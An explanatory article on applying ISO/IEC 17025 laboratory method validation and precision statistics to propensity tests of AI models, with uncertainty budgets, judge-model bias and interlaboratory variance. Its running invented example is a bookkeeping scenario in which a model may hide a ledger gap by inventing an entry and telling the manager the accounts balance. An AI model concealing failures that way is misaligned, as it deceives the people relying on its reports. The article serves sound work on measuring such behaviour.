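# Laboratory method validation under ISO/IEC 17025 and the testing of AI propensities

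## What an accredited laboratory must show before it uses a test method

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories. Laboratories that measure lead in tap water, pesticides in food or the strength of steel follow it so that customers and regulators have grounds to trust their results. The standard sets out what a laboratory must do, and be able to prove it did, before it relies on a test method and for as long as it uses that method. It does not include any test methods itself.

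Propensity testing is much newer than laboratory method validation. A propensity test puts an AI model in a set of scenarios, scores what the model does and reports a rate, such as how often it deceives a user. Propensity means how likely the model is to behave in a certain way under stated conditions. This is different from whether the model is able to behave that way, which is usually easier to determine.

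Anyone who has to act on such a rate, like a waterworks manager with a lead result, needs to know whether another competent laboratory would have found the same figure and how far off it could be. Over decades, testing laboratories have made answering these questions routine, and ISO/IEC 17025 sets out that routine. Once it is clear what the standard requires of any test, we can ask fairly concretely what it would require of a propensity test.

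### Accreditation, scope and certification

A laboratory can follow the standard privately, but formal recognition comes from an accreditation body, whose technical assessors examine the laboratory's work. An applicant to IAS, an American accreditation body, first defines the tests and methods it wants covered, as IAS's *Testing Laboratories* explains. IAS reviews the documents and assesses the laboratory's management system and technical competence. It grants accreditation only after the laboratory has dealt with any faults the assessors found, and then monitors the laboratory periodically. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation* describes much the same process at another American body, with an optional preliminary assessment for applicants who want to identify problems early.

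A laboratory's scope of accreditation is the list of tests it is accredited to perform. Under clause 5.3 of ISO's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), a laboratory must define the range of activities for which it conforms to the standard, and it may claim conformity only for that range. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in drinking water must apply separately for accreditation to test for lead in paint. Customers therefore need to check that a laboratory's scope includes the particular test they want. For example, IAS already accredits cybersecurity laboratories, but a laboratory accredited only for penetration testing could not present a deception rate as an accredited result.

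Accreditation of a laboratory also differs from certification of a product. A laboratory reports what it found in the item it tested, while a certification body decides whether a product meets a set of requirements and attests to it. *Testing (excluding medical examinations)*, from the French accreditation body Cofrac, lists a different standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for product certification. If an accredited evaluator reported that a model deceived users in 7% of runs, the accreditation would be evidence of the evaluator's competence to produce that number. It would not certify the model or show that it is safe or acceptable. A customer can ask the laboratory for a pass or fail verdict, but clause 7.1.3 of ISO/IEC 17025 then requires a clear specification and a decision rule, which describes how the laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it states conformity.

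Accreditation bodies evaluate one another under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Those that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, which is meant to let a regulator in one country accept a test report from another without repeating the test. Until the end of 2025, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran the arrangement for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both ILAC and its sister organisation for certification, the International Accreditation Forum, and it runs a single arrangement. Existing accreditations stay valid through the change.

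The text of ISO/IEC 17025 looks stable. The current edition, the third, dates from November 2017 and follows editions of 1999 and 2005. Its catalogue entry lists it as "confirmed" in August 2023, meaning that ISO's members reviewed it and chose to keep it unchanged. JSA's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a July briefing from the Japanese Standards Association, covers recent work by the ISO committee responsible for the 17000 series. It describes new 2026 editions of the standards for inspection bodies and for certification of persons, and a nearly finished update of ISO/IEC 17065, but no revision of ISO/IEC 17025. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that none is under way. The same committee and ISO's AI committee are also preparing ISO/IEC 42007, which will give guidance on designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems, not on individual laboratories' test methods.

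### What laboratories mean by precision, bias and uncertainty

The standard takes most of its terms from the international vocabulary of metrology (VIM). *Guidelines for checking and validating test, calibration and medical biology methods* (2019), from Luxembourg's accreditation body, OLAS, reprints the entries that matter most to a testing laboratory. This section illustrates them with an invented laboratory that measures lead in drinking water.

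The laboratory buys a bottle of water from a specialist producer, whose certificate gives the lead content as 10.0 micrograms per litre. This bottle is a reference material, an item whose relevant property is known well enough to check a method against it. In one morning, one analyst measures it five times on the same instrument and gets 10.3, 10.5, 10.4, 10.6 and 10.2. The closeness of those five results is the method's repeatability. It describes the scatter under the most favourable conditions, because everything that could be kept the same was.

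Over the next three months, two other analysts measure the same water, and the laboratory recalibrates the instrument twice and replaces a pump. Results now range from 9.9 to 10.9. Intermediate precision is the agreement between results under these looser conditions within one laboratory. It is usually a better guide to the results customers will get, because their samples arrive on different days.

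Then ten other laboratories measure portions of the same water by the same method, and their results run from 9.1 to 11.6. Reproducibility is how closely these results agree. In machine learning, the word often means that someone can rerun the code and obtain the same output, but rerunning a calculation doesn't test reproducibility in the metrologist's sense. The VIM also allows laboratories to use different procedures in the comparison, and recommends stating which conditions changed and which did not.

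The average over the three months was 10.4, against a certified value of 10.0, so the method reads about 0.4 too high. This systematic difference is called bias, and none of these three terms covers it. More repeats would estimate the method's average more precisely but would not reduce the bias, which the laboratory could not have detected without the certified bottle.

Measurement uncertainty is the range of values that could reasonably be attributed to the thing measured, given every known source of error. For example, a laboratory might report 8.0 micrograms per litre, plus or minus 1.1. The VIM distinguishes two ways of evaluating the components of this uncertainty. Type A evaluation uses the statistical scatter of repeated measurements, while Type B uses other information, such as a certificate or long experience with the instrument. Both are legitimate, and most uncertainty statements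 combine them.

Propensity testing also relies heavily on the term "measurand", which is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine, including the conditions that define it. An example is "the concentration of lead in the first litre from the kitchen tap after six hours without use". "The lead in this house's water" is too vague to be a measurand, because water that has stood overnight in a lead pipe carries more lead than water from the same tap after it has run for a few minutes. If one of two excellent laboratories ran the tap first, they can get very different results without either making a measurement error, because they measured different things. Even a careful definition leaves some vagueness, which the VIM calls "definitional uncertainty" and counts as part of the total measurement uncertainty.

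### Choosing, verifying and validating a method

Under clause 7.2, if the customer has not named a method, the laboratory chooses an appropriate one and tells the customer which it chose. The clause recommends methods from published standards, reputable technical organisations, the scientific literature or the equipment manufacturer. It also permits methods the laboratory has modified or developed itself.

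The evidence a laboratory must then provide depends on where the method came from. If someone else has already validated the method, clause 7.2.1.5 requires verification, which means evidence that the laboratory can achieve the performance the method calls for. A water laboratory that adopts a published method for measuring lead must show that its own staff, using its own instrument, get results as precise and accurate as the method requires, but it does not have to show again that the method works.

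Clause 7.2.2.1 requires a laboratory to validate any non-standard method, any method it developed itself, and any standard method it uses outside the intended scope. Validation means providing evidence that the method is fit for a stated use. ISO's definition gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water that is then validated for human serum as well. Even if the chemistry is identical, the evidence from water does not automatically show that the procedure is fit for use on serum.

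A note to the clause names six techniques for validation:

- checking bias and precision with reference standards or reference materials, as with the certified bottle;
- assessing systematically the factors that influence the result;
- varying controlled parameters to see whether the method is robust, where the standard's own examples are the temperature of an incubator and the volume dispensed;
- comparing results with those of other validated methods;
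- comparing results between laboratories;
- evaluating the uncertainty from the theory of the method and practical experience with it.

Under the note, a laboratory can use these techniques singly or in combination. The standard itself requires validation to be "as extensive as is necessary" for the application. It does not require several laboratories to try a method before it counts as valid. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Method validation* treats a similar list the same way. Analytical chemists also have agreed guidance for a laboratory that works alone, in OIV's *Harmonised guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis*.

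Studies across laboratories are an established practice, mostly at the stage when standard methods are developed. BSI's *Water quality guidance and requirements for designing an interlaboratory trial* covers the trials that validate new standardised methods for water analysis. Whoever writes a method for a whole industry needs to know how it performs when other laboratories use it. A laboratory that uses its own method for its own customers may need less evidence.

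Clause 7.2.2.1 makes the extent of validation depend on how the result will be used. A modest validation is enough when little depends on the result, but the clause requires much more when the result decides whether a town closes its water supply or a company releases a model. An assessor can reject a file with too little evidence. OLAS grants accreditation only if the laboratory has finished its validation by the time of the audit. It expects a file that describes the method, identifies the critical points, gives the measured performance and concludes whether the method is fit for its purpose.

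OLAS also lists what the file should contain in a table that has separate entries for quantitative methods, which report a number, and qualitative methods, which report a category such as present or absent. For a quantitative test, a laboratory should normally establish repeatability, intermediate precision, trueness (freedom from bias), uncertainty, detection limit, limit of quantification, specificity and robustness, and identify and control the factors that influence the result. For a qualitative test, OLAS marks trueness and uncertainty as not applicable, and repeatability as needed only where appropriate. OLAS accepts that some entries may not apply in a given field, or that a literature review may cover them.

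A propensity test falls on both sides of this division, because each run is classified as deceptive or not, while the report gives a rate. It would be hard for an evaluator to defend using the less demanding column on the basis of the individual classifications, since the customer is buying the rate.

### Uncertainty, and the checks that never stop

Clause 7.6 requires a laboratory to identify what contributes to the uncertainty of its results, including any contribution from sampling, and to evaluate that uncertainty. If a test does not permit a rigorous evaluation, the laboratory may instead estimate the uncertainty from an understanding of the method's theory or from practical experience of its performance. A laboratory in a young field can therefore comply without a complete mathematical model of its errors.

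This concession is narrow, because the laboratory must still produce an estimate and have a basis for it. Getting a stable rate over many runs supports a claim about repeatability, but it doesn't justify leaving out the instrument's bias or the effect of choosing these test conditions over other reasonable ones.

A laboratory validates a method before using it, and clause 7.7 covers the checks that follow, since instruments can drift and people can become careless. *ISO/IEC 17025:2017 Ensuring the validity of results* (2021), from BMTA, a British association for measurement and testing, sets out the eleven activities that the clause names. They include measuring reference or quality control materials, plotting results for a check standard on a control chart to reveal drift, repeating tests by the same or another method, retesting items that the laboratory has kept, and adding blind samples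 to the normal workload. BMTA adds that not every laboratory needs to do all eleven.

The clause also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories, where such comparisons are available. ANSI's *Ensuring the Validity of Results in ISO/IEC 17025:2017* highlights regular participation in proficiency tests, in which laboratories measure the same item independently and an organiser scores each against an assigned value. OLAS calls participation in interlaboratory tests essential for control over time, "if they exist". Although proficiency tests and validation studies both involve many laboratories and one item, the organiser of a proficiency test largely takes the method for granted and checks the laboratories.

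Clause 6.5 requires traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations that links a result to a reference, if possible to the International System of Units. Such a chain exists for lead concentration, but not for a rate of deception or for many other things that accredited laboratories test every day. For these, clause 6.5.3 allows other references, such as certified values of reference materials, or the results of specified methods that are clearly described and accepted as fit for the intended use.

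### The parts of a propensity test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model lies to cover up a failure. The model plays a bookkeeping assistant at a fictional wholesaler, with access to a ledger and a mailbox and instructions to reconcile the month's accounts by five o'clock. The evaluator has planted a 4,000-euro gap in the ledger that nothing in the files explains. At five, the manager writes to ask whether the accounts balance. The model can admit the gap, or it can invent an entry and reply that they do. The evaluator runs this scenario 200 times, and a second language model, the judge model, uses written criteria to mark each transcript as deceptive or honest. If it marks 14 as deceptive, the measured rate of deception is 7%.

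That figure is for one scenario. A serious test would use many scenarios, but it would still include the same five parts, each with a rough counterpart in the water laboratory.

| Part | In the bookkeeping test | Counterpart in the lead test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model under test, identified by version and date | The test item: the water in the bottle |
| Scaffold | The software that gives the model its instructions, mailbox, ledger and memory | Apparatus, or in some cases part of the test item |
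| Scenarios | The planted gap, the deadline, the manager's question | The procedure, together with the choice of taps and times |
| Sampling settings | Randomness of the output, length limits, allowance for reasoning | Instrument settings that the procedure fixes |
| Scorer | The judge model and its written criteria | The measuring instrument |

The scorer is the part of an AI propensity test that fits most easily into the standard, because clause 6.4.1 counts software as equipment if it can influence the results. Clause 6.4.5 requires measuring equipment to be capable of the accuracy needed for a valid result, so a judge model that misses a third of all lies is faulty equipment.

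The scaffold is harder to classify, because its status depends on what the customer wants to know. If the question is about a bookkeeping product that a company sells with the model inside it, the product's scaffold is part of the test item and the evaluator must not change it. If the question is about the model in general, the evaluator builds a scaffold for the test. That scaffold is apparatus, and the evaluator has to know how it affects the result. The same software could be either, so the evaluator can classify it only once the measurand is properly defined.

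The comparison with chemical analysis is weaker when it comes to scenarios. Lead is in the water whether or not anyone measures it, but whether a model deceives depends on the situation the evaluator gives it. Propensity tests are more like impact and fire tests on materials. How a panel breaks under a standard blow is a good measurand as long as everyone agrees on the blow. Similarly, the scenarios in a propensity test are part of the definition of what the evaluator measures, so changing them may change the quantity itself as well as the error in measuring it. A full statement of the measurand would be something like "the proportion of runs in which this version of the model, in this scaffold and at these settings, deceives the user by these criteria, across situations drawn from this described set."

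An evaluator could rely on verification instead of validation only where an established method exists, and such methods are scarce. One international guide for outside evaluators is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Some of its advice would be familiar to a laboratory assessor, such as checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it deals mainly with capability tests and excludes propensity evaluations, which it says later publications may cover.

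So an evaluator who wrote the bookkeeping scenario has a laboratory-developed method and must validate it. An evaluator who takes a set of scenarios from a published paper has a somewhat better case for only verifying the method, since the standard recommends methods from scientific journals and OLAS lets its technical auditors decide whether such a method counts as a standard one. But verifying a method means showing that the laboratory can achieve its required performance. If the paper gives no figures for precision or bias, there is no required performance to check against, and the evaluator must validate the method.

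The stated use matters here as much as it did for nitrogen in serum. Evidence that the bookkeeping test can distinguish two versions of a model would support using it to compare versions, but would not show that 7% is close to the rate at which the model deceives real managers in real firms, where nobody plants the gap and the ledgers are messier. The International Network uses the term "external validity" for the extent to which results hold outside test conditions. An evaluator who wants to claim that the 7% applies to real firms has to validate the test for that use.

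When a laboratory changes a validated method, clause 7.2.2.2 requires it to determine the effect of the change and to validate the method again if the change affects the original validation. An evaluator who replaces the judge model, even with a newer and better one, has replaced the measuring instrument and has to find out whether the scores moved before comparing the new results with the old figures.

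## Precision and uncertainty when the result is a rate of behaviour

If 14 of 200 runs of the bookkeeping test are deceptive, the rate is 7%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Even reporting that much would be unusual. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a count of more than 400 published benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. But the standard error covers only chance variation in those 200 runs, not how far another laboratory's figure might differ. Clause 7.6 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to identify the other contributions to its uncertainty too. Statistical theory shows how these contributions combine and which of them more runs can't reduce.

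### A result as the sum of three parts

Testing laboratories usually work out the precision of a method with the ISO 5725 series of standards. Several laboratories test identical items by the same written method, and each repeats the test several times. Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, give the model behind the analysis:

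result = general mean + laboratory effect + random error

The general mean is what all laboratories would find on average. The laboratory effect is the amount by which one laboratory's results run high or low. It stays the same through all of that laboratory's repeats, and averages zero across laboratories. The random error is different every time. If the last two are independent of each other, their variances add up:

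reproducibility variance = between-laboratory variance + repeatability variance

Averaging repeats reduces the random error but doesn't change the laboratory effect, just as it doesn't change the bias in the lead results. If all the laboratories share an error, for instance because they all use the same judge model, that error goes into the general mean and the study doesn't detect it.

### When each run gives only a yes or a no

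ISO 5725 assumes that random errors follow a normal distribution and that their variance is the same in every laboratory. The first assumption fails for a single run of a propensity test, because the run scores either 1 (deceptive) or 0 (honest). The second fails as soon as laboratories find different rates, because the variance of this score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a 1. The variance is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.0475 when p is 5% and 0.0099 when p is 1%. Below 50%, a laboratory with a higher rate therefore has a larger repeatability variance even if its work is just as careful, and a precision figure obtained on a model that often deceives doesn't apply to one that rarely does.

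Takeshita and Suzuki deal with this by letting each laboratory have its own rate. Their method has four steps:

1. Each laboratory has a long-run rate, which it would reach after endless runs. The model draws these rates from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average rate is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means that laboratories agree more closely.
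2. Within a laboratory, each run is like the toss of a weighted coin that comes up "yes" at that laboratory's rate. The number of yeses in n runs then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution.
3. The repeatability variance is the average of p(1 − p) over laboratories, which works out at ab/((a + b)(a + b + 1)). The between-laboratory variance is the variance of the long-run rates, which is the repeatability variance divided by a + b.
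4. To estimate these from data, the analyst averages p(1 − p) over the laboratories' observed rates and multiplies by n/(n − 1). This gives the repeatability variance. The analyst then takes the variance of the observed rates and subtracts the part that sampling alone would produce, which is the repeatability variance divided by n. What remains is the between-laboratory variance.

In one example from food safety, ten laboratories each tested for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes* five times. Eight detected it every time, and two detected it three times out of five. The average detection rate was 92%, with a repeatability variance of 0.060 and a between-laboratory variance of 0.016.

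The method has a limit, which Takeshita and Suzuki acknowledge. For single runs, the reproducibility variance depends only on the average rate p, because the within- and between-laboratory variances always add up to p(1 − p). If five laboratories all have a long-run rate of 5%, the reproducibility variance is 0.0475. It is also 0.0475 if four have a rate of zero and one has a rate of 25%, even though the laboratories then differ widely. A report on a propensity test should therefore give the between-laboratory variance separately.

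### Five laboratories test one model

In an invented example, five laboratories test the same version of a model by the same written method. Each runs 200 trials, and they find deception in 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11% of their trials, a mean of 5%.

The variance of those five results is 12.5 squared points. Sampling alone would produce about 2.3 of this, since the simple binomial standard error for one laboratory is roughly 1.5 points. The other 10.2 comes from differences between laboratories and corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Both sources of variation affect any single laboratory's result.

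| | 200 trials each | 20,000 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error from sampling | 1.5 points | 0.15 points |
| Between-laboratory standard deviation | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Standard uncertainty of one laboratory's result | 3.5 points | 3.2 points |

Running a hundred times as many trials reduces the uncertainty by about a tenth. The laboratory that found 5% would report a 95% range of about 2 to 8% from its own data. Doubling the full standard uncertainty gives 5% plus or minus 7 percentage points, which extends below zero, so a symmetric range no longer makes sense. A beta distribution fitted to the five results puts 95% of laboratories' long-run rates between roughly 1 and 13%.

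Comparisons are affected more, because the difference between two results has a larger spread than either result. Two of these laboratories could easily differ by 7 or 8 points on the same model, and would differ by more than about 10 points one time in twenty. If one laboratory measured last year's version at 11% and another measures this year's at 4%, the customer has little reason to believe that the model improved.

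The 3.2 points come from one laboratory, the one that found 11%. Without it, the other four differ by no more than sampling would produce, and the estimated between-laboratory variance drops to zero. Chance is a poor explanation for the fifth result. By a chi-squared test, the standard check on whether several groups share one rate, five laboratories with the same rate would differ this much about 3 times in 10,000. (The test needs at least five expected events per laboratory, which takes 100 runs each at a rate of 5% and 500 each at 1%.) The fifth laboratory presumably did something differently, and finding out what would be more useful than a better estimate of the variance. But five laboratories are too few to show how common such a laboratory is. If their results came from a normal distribution, its standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 10 points.

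### What ISO's report on binary methods adds

ISO's *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (ISO/TR 27877, 2021) states that ISO's main series, ISO 5725, is "not suitable mathematically" for analysing binary data, and that no guidance had previously existed. As a technical report, it describes and compares five methods without requiring any of them. The five do not include the beta-binomial treatment, but one of them, an adaptation of ISO 5725, gives the same estimates of variance.

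Another method replaces variances with probabilities. Accordance is the probability that two results from the same laboratory are identical, and concordance is the same probability for two results from different laboratories. Both are easy to explain to a customer, but they work badly for rare behaviour. In the invented example, both are between 90 and 91% and they differ by only a fifth of a percentage point, although one laboratory found more than five times the rate of another. This happens because nearly all runs are honest in every laboratory, so nearly all pairs of runs agree. An evaluator who reported only these two figures would make the laboratories look almost the same.

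One of the remaining three methods extends the analysis of variance to ordered categories, which would suit a judge model that grades deception as none, mild or serious. The other two compare results with known correct answers, and ISO's examples include classifying lung tumours. One measures how often the classification is right, and the other, the kappa coefficient, adjusts for agreement by chance. A judge that marked every transcript honest would be right 95% of the time on a model that deceives in 5% of runs, but its kappa would be zero. ISO also renames two machine-learning measures "CM-accuracy" and "CM-precision", because "accuracy" and "precision" already mean something else in ISO 5725.

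### Many runs of few scenarios

The arithmetic that applies to laboratories also applies to scenarios within one laboratory. Some scenarios are much more likely than others to lead a model to deceive. Once an evaluator has run the bookkeeping scenario 20 times, a 21st run adds a little information about that scenario and almost none about the others the evaluator might have written. Because the runs share a scenario, they are not independent evidence about the model's general rate of deception.

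Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which equals the share of the variance in single runs that lies between scenarios. The formula follows from the beta-binomial model, in which ρ equals 1/(a + b + 1). Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. The table assumes a rate of 5% and an invented ρ of 0.3.

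| Scenarios × runs of each | Total runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 200 | 200 | 60.7 | 3 | 12 points |
| 10 × 20 | 200 | 6.7 | 30 | 4.0 points |
| 10 × 200 | 2,000 | 60.7 | 33 | 3.8 points |
| 40 × 5 | 200 | 2.2 | 91 | 2.3 points |
| 200 × 1 | 200 | 1.0 | 200 | 1.5 points |

Running the same ten scenarios ten times as often barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 200 runs over 40 scenarios cuts it by more than 40%. Even a small correlation matters when the groups are large. In the five-laboratory example ρ is only about 0.02, but with 200 trials per laboratory the design effect is 5.2, so each laboratory's trials give as much information about the general mean as about 38 independent trials would.

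This assumes that the scenarios are independent. If an evaluator makes 200 scenarios by changing the names and sums of money in one story, the effective sample size is closer to 1 than to 200.

The usual error formula leaves out all of this, and its intervals become less reliable with more data. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated evaluations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When calculated from one judge and one wording of its prompt, 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons. The intervals had narrowed around the average for that one set-up, which differed from the average over all the judges and prompts in the study.

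Independence matters just as much when no deceptive runs are observed. If an evaluator sees none in 200 independent trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1.5%.

### An uncertainty budget for a propensity rate

Laboratories use an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each source of error with its size as a standard uncertainty. If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard uncertainties. The invented budget below is for a rate of about 5%, estimated from 40 scenarios with five runs each.

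| Source | What could have been different | Where the size comes from | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The outcome of each run | Statistics on the runs | 1.3 points |
| Choice of scenarios | Which 40 scenarios the evaluator drew | Statistics, if the scenarios sample a described set | 1.9 points |
| Scorer error | Which transcripts the judge misclassifies | A comparison with human scores | 1.9 points |
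| Settings | Randomness of output, scaffold, wording of instructions | Deliberate changes of conditions | 1.0 point |
| Laboratory | Everything else another laboratory would do differently | Tests by other laboratories | 2.0 points |
| Combined | | | 3.7 points |

With endless runs of the same 40 scenarios, the first line would drop to zero, but the combined figure would fall only from 3.7 to 3.5.

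An evaluator can calculate the first two lines from data it already has, but the second generalises only to the kinds of scenario the evaluator could have drawn. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark whose results are precise but incomplete because it leaves out coded hate speech. If no scenario tests whether a model hides its own mistakes, no formula can estimate how often it does.

The scorer line needs an experiment, though a fairly cheap one. Suppose that people check a sample of transcripts and find that the judge catches 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. A measured rate of 7% then corresponds to a true rate of about 4.6%:

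(0.07 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.046

Over a third of the measured deception was false alarms. This is a bias, and the evaluator should correct it before calculating any uncertainty. The correction also adds uncertainty. If the 3% false-alarm rate came from three errors in 100 honest transcripts, it is uncertain by about 1.7 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 1.9 points in the budget. Having people check more honest transcripts would reduce this uncertainty.

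*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges* treats running statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores as the most dangerous of the common mistakes it discusses, and offers tests that correct for the judge's bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using several judges or prediction-powered inference, which combines a small set of human scores with a much larger set of machine scores.

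The settings line also needs experiments, because data collected at one setting contain no information about any other. For example, the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, reflect only reruns of the same 89 tasks. With those intervals, 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models on the leaderboard are distinguishable. When Messing added the variation between scaffolds, estimated from runs under six scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

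With so many possible experiments, an evaluator has to decide which to pay for. Messing's answer is a small pilot that varies scenarios, prompts and judges together, to estimate how much variance each contributes. The variance of a planned test is then, leaving out the terms for interactions,

scenario variance / number of scenarios + prompt variance / number of prompts + judge variance / number of judges + run variance / total runs

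Each term shrinks only with its own count, so the pilot tells the evaluator what to buy more of. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, where judges were the largest source, Messing projected that three prompts and three judges in place of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination in the study would gain only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. (MLCommons paid for this work, but the results hardly flatter ordinary practice in benchmarking.)

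A single evaluator has no data from which to calculate the laboratory line of the budget. If other laboratories test the same model, the evaluator has to avoid counting errors twice. When every laboratory chooses its own judge and scenarios, the spread between their results already includes the effect of those choices, so a between-laboratory figure like the 3.2 points above would replace several lines of the budget instead of being added to them.

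### From benchmarks as instruments to mixed models

In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) treat AI tests as measurements in the metrologist's sense. They point out that nobody in other sciences reports a mass or a length without the precision of the instrument and the smallest change it can detect. AI researchers, they argue, routinely declare one system better than another without checking whether their benchmark can detect so small a difference. Their example is a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity and researchers had cited over 1,500 times. Under the rules they take from metrology, changing the raters' guidelines creates a new instrument. Changing a judge model's written criteria would also create one.

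Dieste, Uyaguari and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to software in *Test cases as a measurement instrument in experimentation*. They scored the same programs, written by 37 professional programmers at two companies, with two suites of automatic tests, and compared the scores using ISO 5725 and other methods. Both suites exercised nearly all of the code in correct solutions, and their scores were correlated. Yet the scores for the same piece of code could differ by as much as 60%. On the first suite, programmers at one company scored 24 points lower on one task than on the other, but on the second suite they scored 21 points higher. Two sets of deception scenarios could likewise look equally thorough and give correlated results, yet produce very different rates for the same model.

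The most substantial official work so far comes from NIST, the American standards institute. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and separated two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. NIST's summary, *New Report*, explains that the two need different calculations, and that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For a propensity test, more runs of the same ten scenarios help if the customer wants the rate on those ten. They help very little if the customer wants the rate in situations like them, which is usually what the customer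 wants.

For generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models. In a propensity test, such a model would look like this:

log-odds of deception in a run = overall level + scenario effect

The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and using them keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1. The scenario effects are "random", meaning that the analysis treats the scenarios as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much the effects vary across that population. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) also includes a random effect for each prompt, because several runs of one prompt are repeated observations of the same thing.

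The method then splits the variance into variance between questions and variance within them. In NIST's example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about logical fallacies. Scores on the table tasks varied more from question to question, but the models were less consistent on any given question in the fallacy tasks. Two deception tests with the same rate could differ in this way too. The model might lie nearly every time in a few scenarios of one test but only occasionally in every scenario of the other, and a company would fix these two problems differently.

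The drawback is that these statistical models require more assumptions, for example about how the scenario effects are distributed. NIST argues that evaluators should disclose these assumptions, and that the models provide some means of checking them.

NIST's summary describes only these two parts of the variance, with no third part for the laboratory. Messing's framework has no laboratory term either. An analyst can add a laboratory effect to the equation, and another term for laboratories that differ more on some scenarios than on others, but estimating them takes results from several laboratories. In a pilot of a broader evaluation programme called ARIA, NIST lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty among the methods it is still developing.

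Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026) argue in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies* that the laboratory effect should also be random. An analysis that treats each laboratory as a fixed category can detect that these five differ, but it can't estimate how much laboratories in general vary, which is what a customer choosing a sixth laboratory needs to know. Their model also separates laboratories whose results are high or low at every dose from those whose results change more or less for the same change in dose. The equivalent distinction would matter a good deal for propensity tests, because an evaluator whose rates are higher by the same amount for every model still ranks the models correctly, but one whose scenarios elicit the behaviour more from some models than from others may not.

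Five laboratories examined lung fluid from rats exposed to nanomaterials. When the model was applied to their results, the variance between laboratories for one enzyme was about eleven times the variance within them (1.35 against 0.119, on a logarithmic scale). For total protein, the variance between laboratories was less than a third of the variance within them (0.025 against 0.086). Laboratories that agree well on one quantity can disagree badly on another, so a between-laboratory figure for deception would be a poor guide to how well the same evaluators agree on flattery.

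## Repeating and rescoring the same test in one laboratory

An evaluator working alone can learn a lot about a propensity test's precision by repeating the test and by rescoring its transcripts. Repeating the whole test with the same model version, scaffold, scenarios, settings and scorer shows how much the final rate varies between runs. Rescoring the stored transcripts shows how much of that variation comes from the scorer, because the model's behaviour is fixed. Chemists find it harder to separate variation in the measurement from other variation, because measuring a water sample usually uses some of it up.

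*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents use software tools on tasks involving images, includes repeats of the whole test and of the scoring alone. Over three complete reruns, the success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. Over three rescorings of fixed transcripts, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points, so the results varied about as much from rescoring alone as from rerunning everything. These standard deviations are small, but they are imprecise because each comes from only three repeats. If the results follow a normal distribution, an estimate of 1.21 points from three repeats is compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.6 to 7.6 points.

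### Why identical settings give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws a token using those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the more likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs should give identical output.

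In practice, repeated runs of the same test often give different results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs of each of six coding-agent configurations on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software faults to fix. Results varied measurably even at temperature zero, because of the software that runs the model and the environments the agents worked in.

Rounding is part of the reason that repeated runs of the same test can differ. In a computer's standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A server that handles many customers' requests together may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so one different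 word near the start can lead to a completely different transcript. The environment also adds variation, for instance when a tool times out or a simulated user words a question differently.

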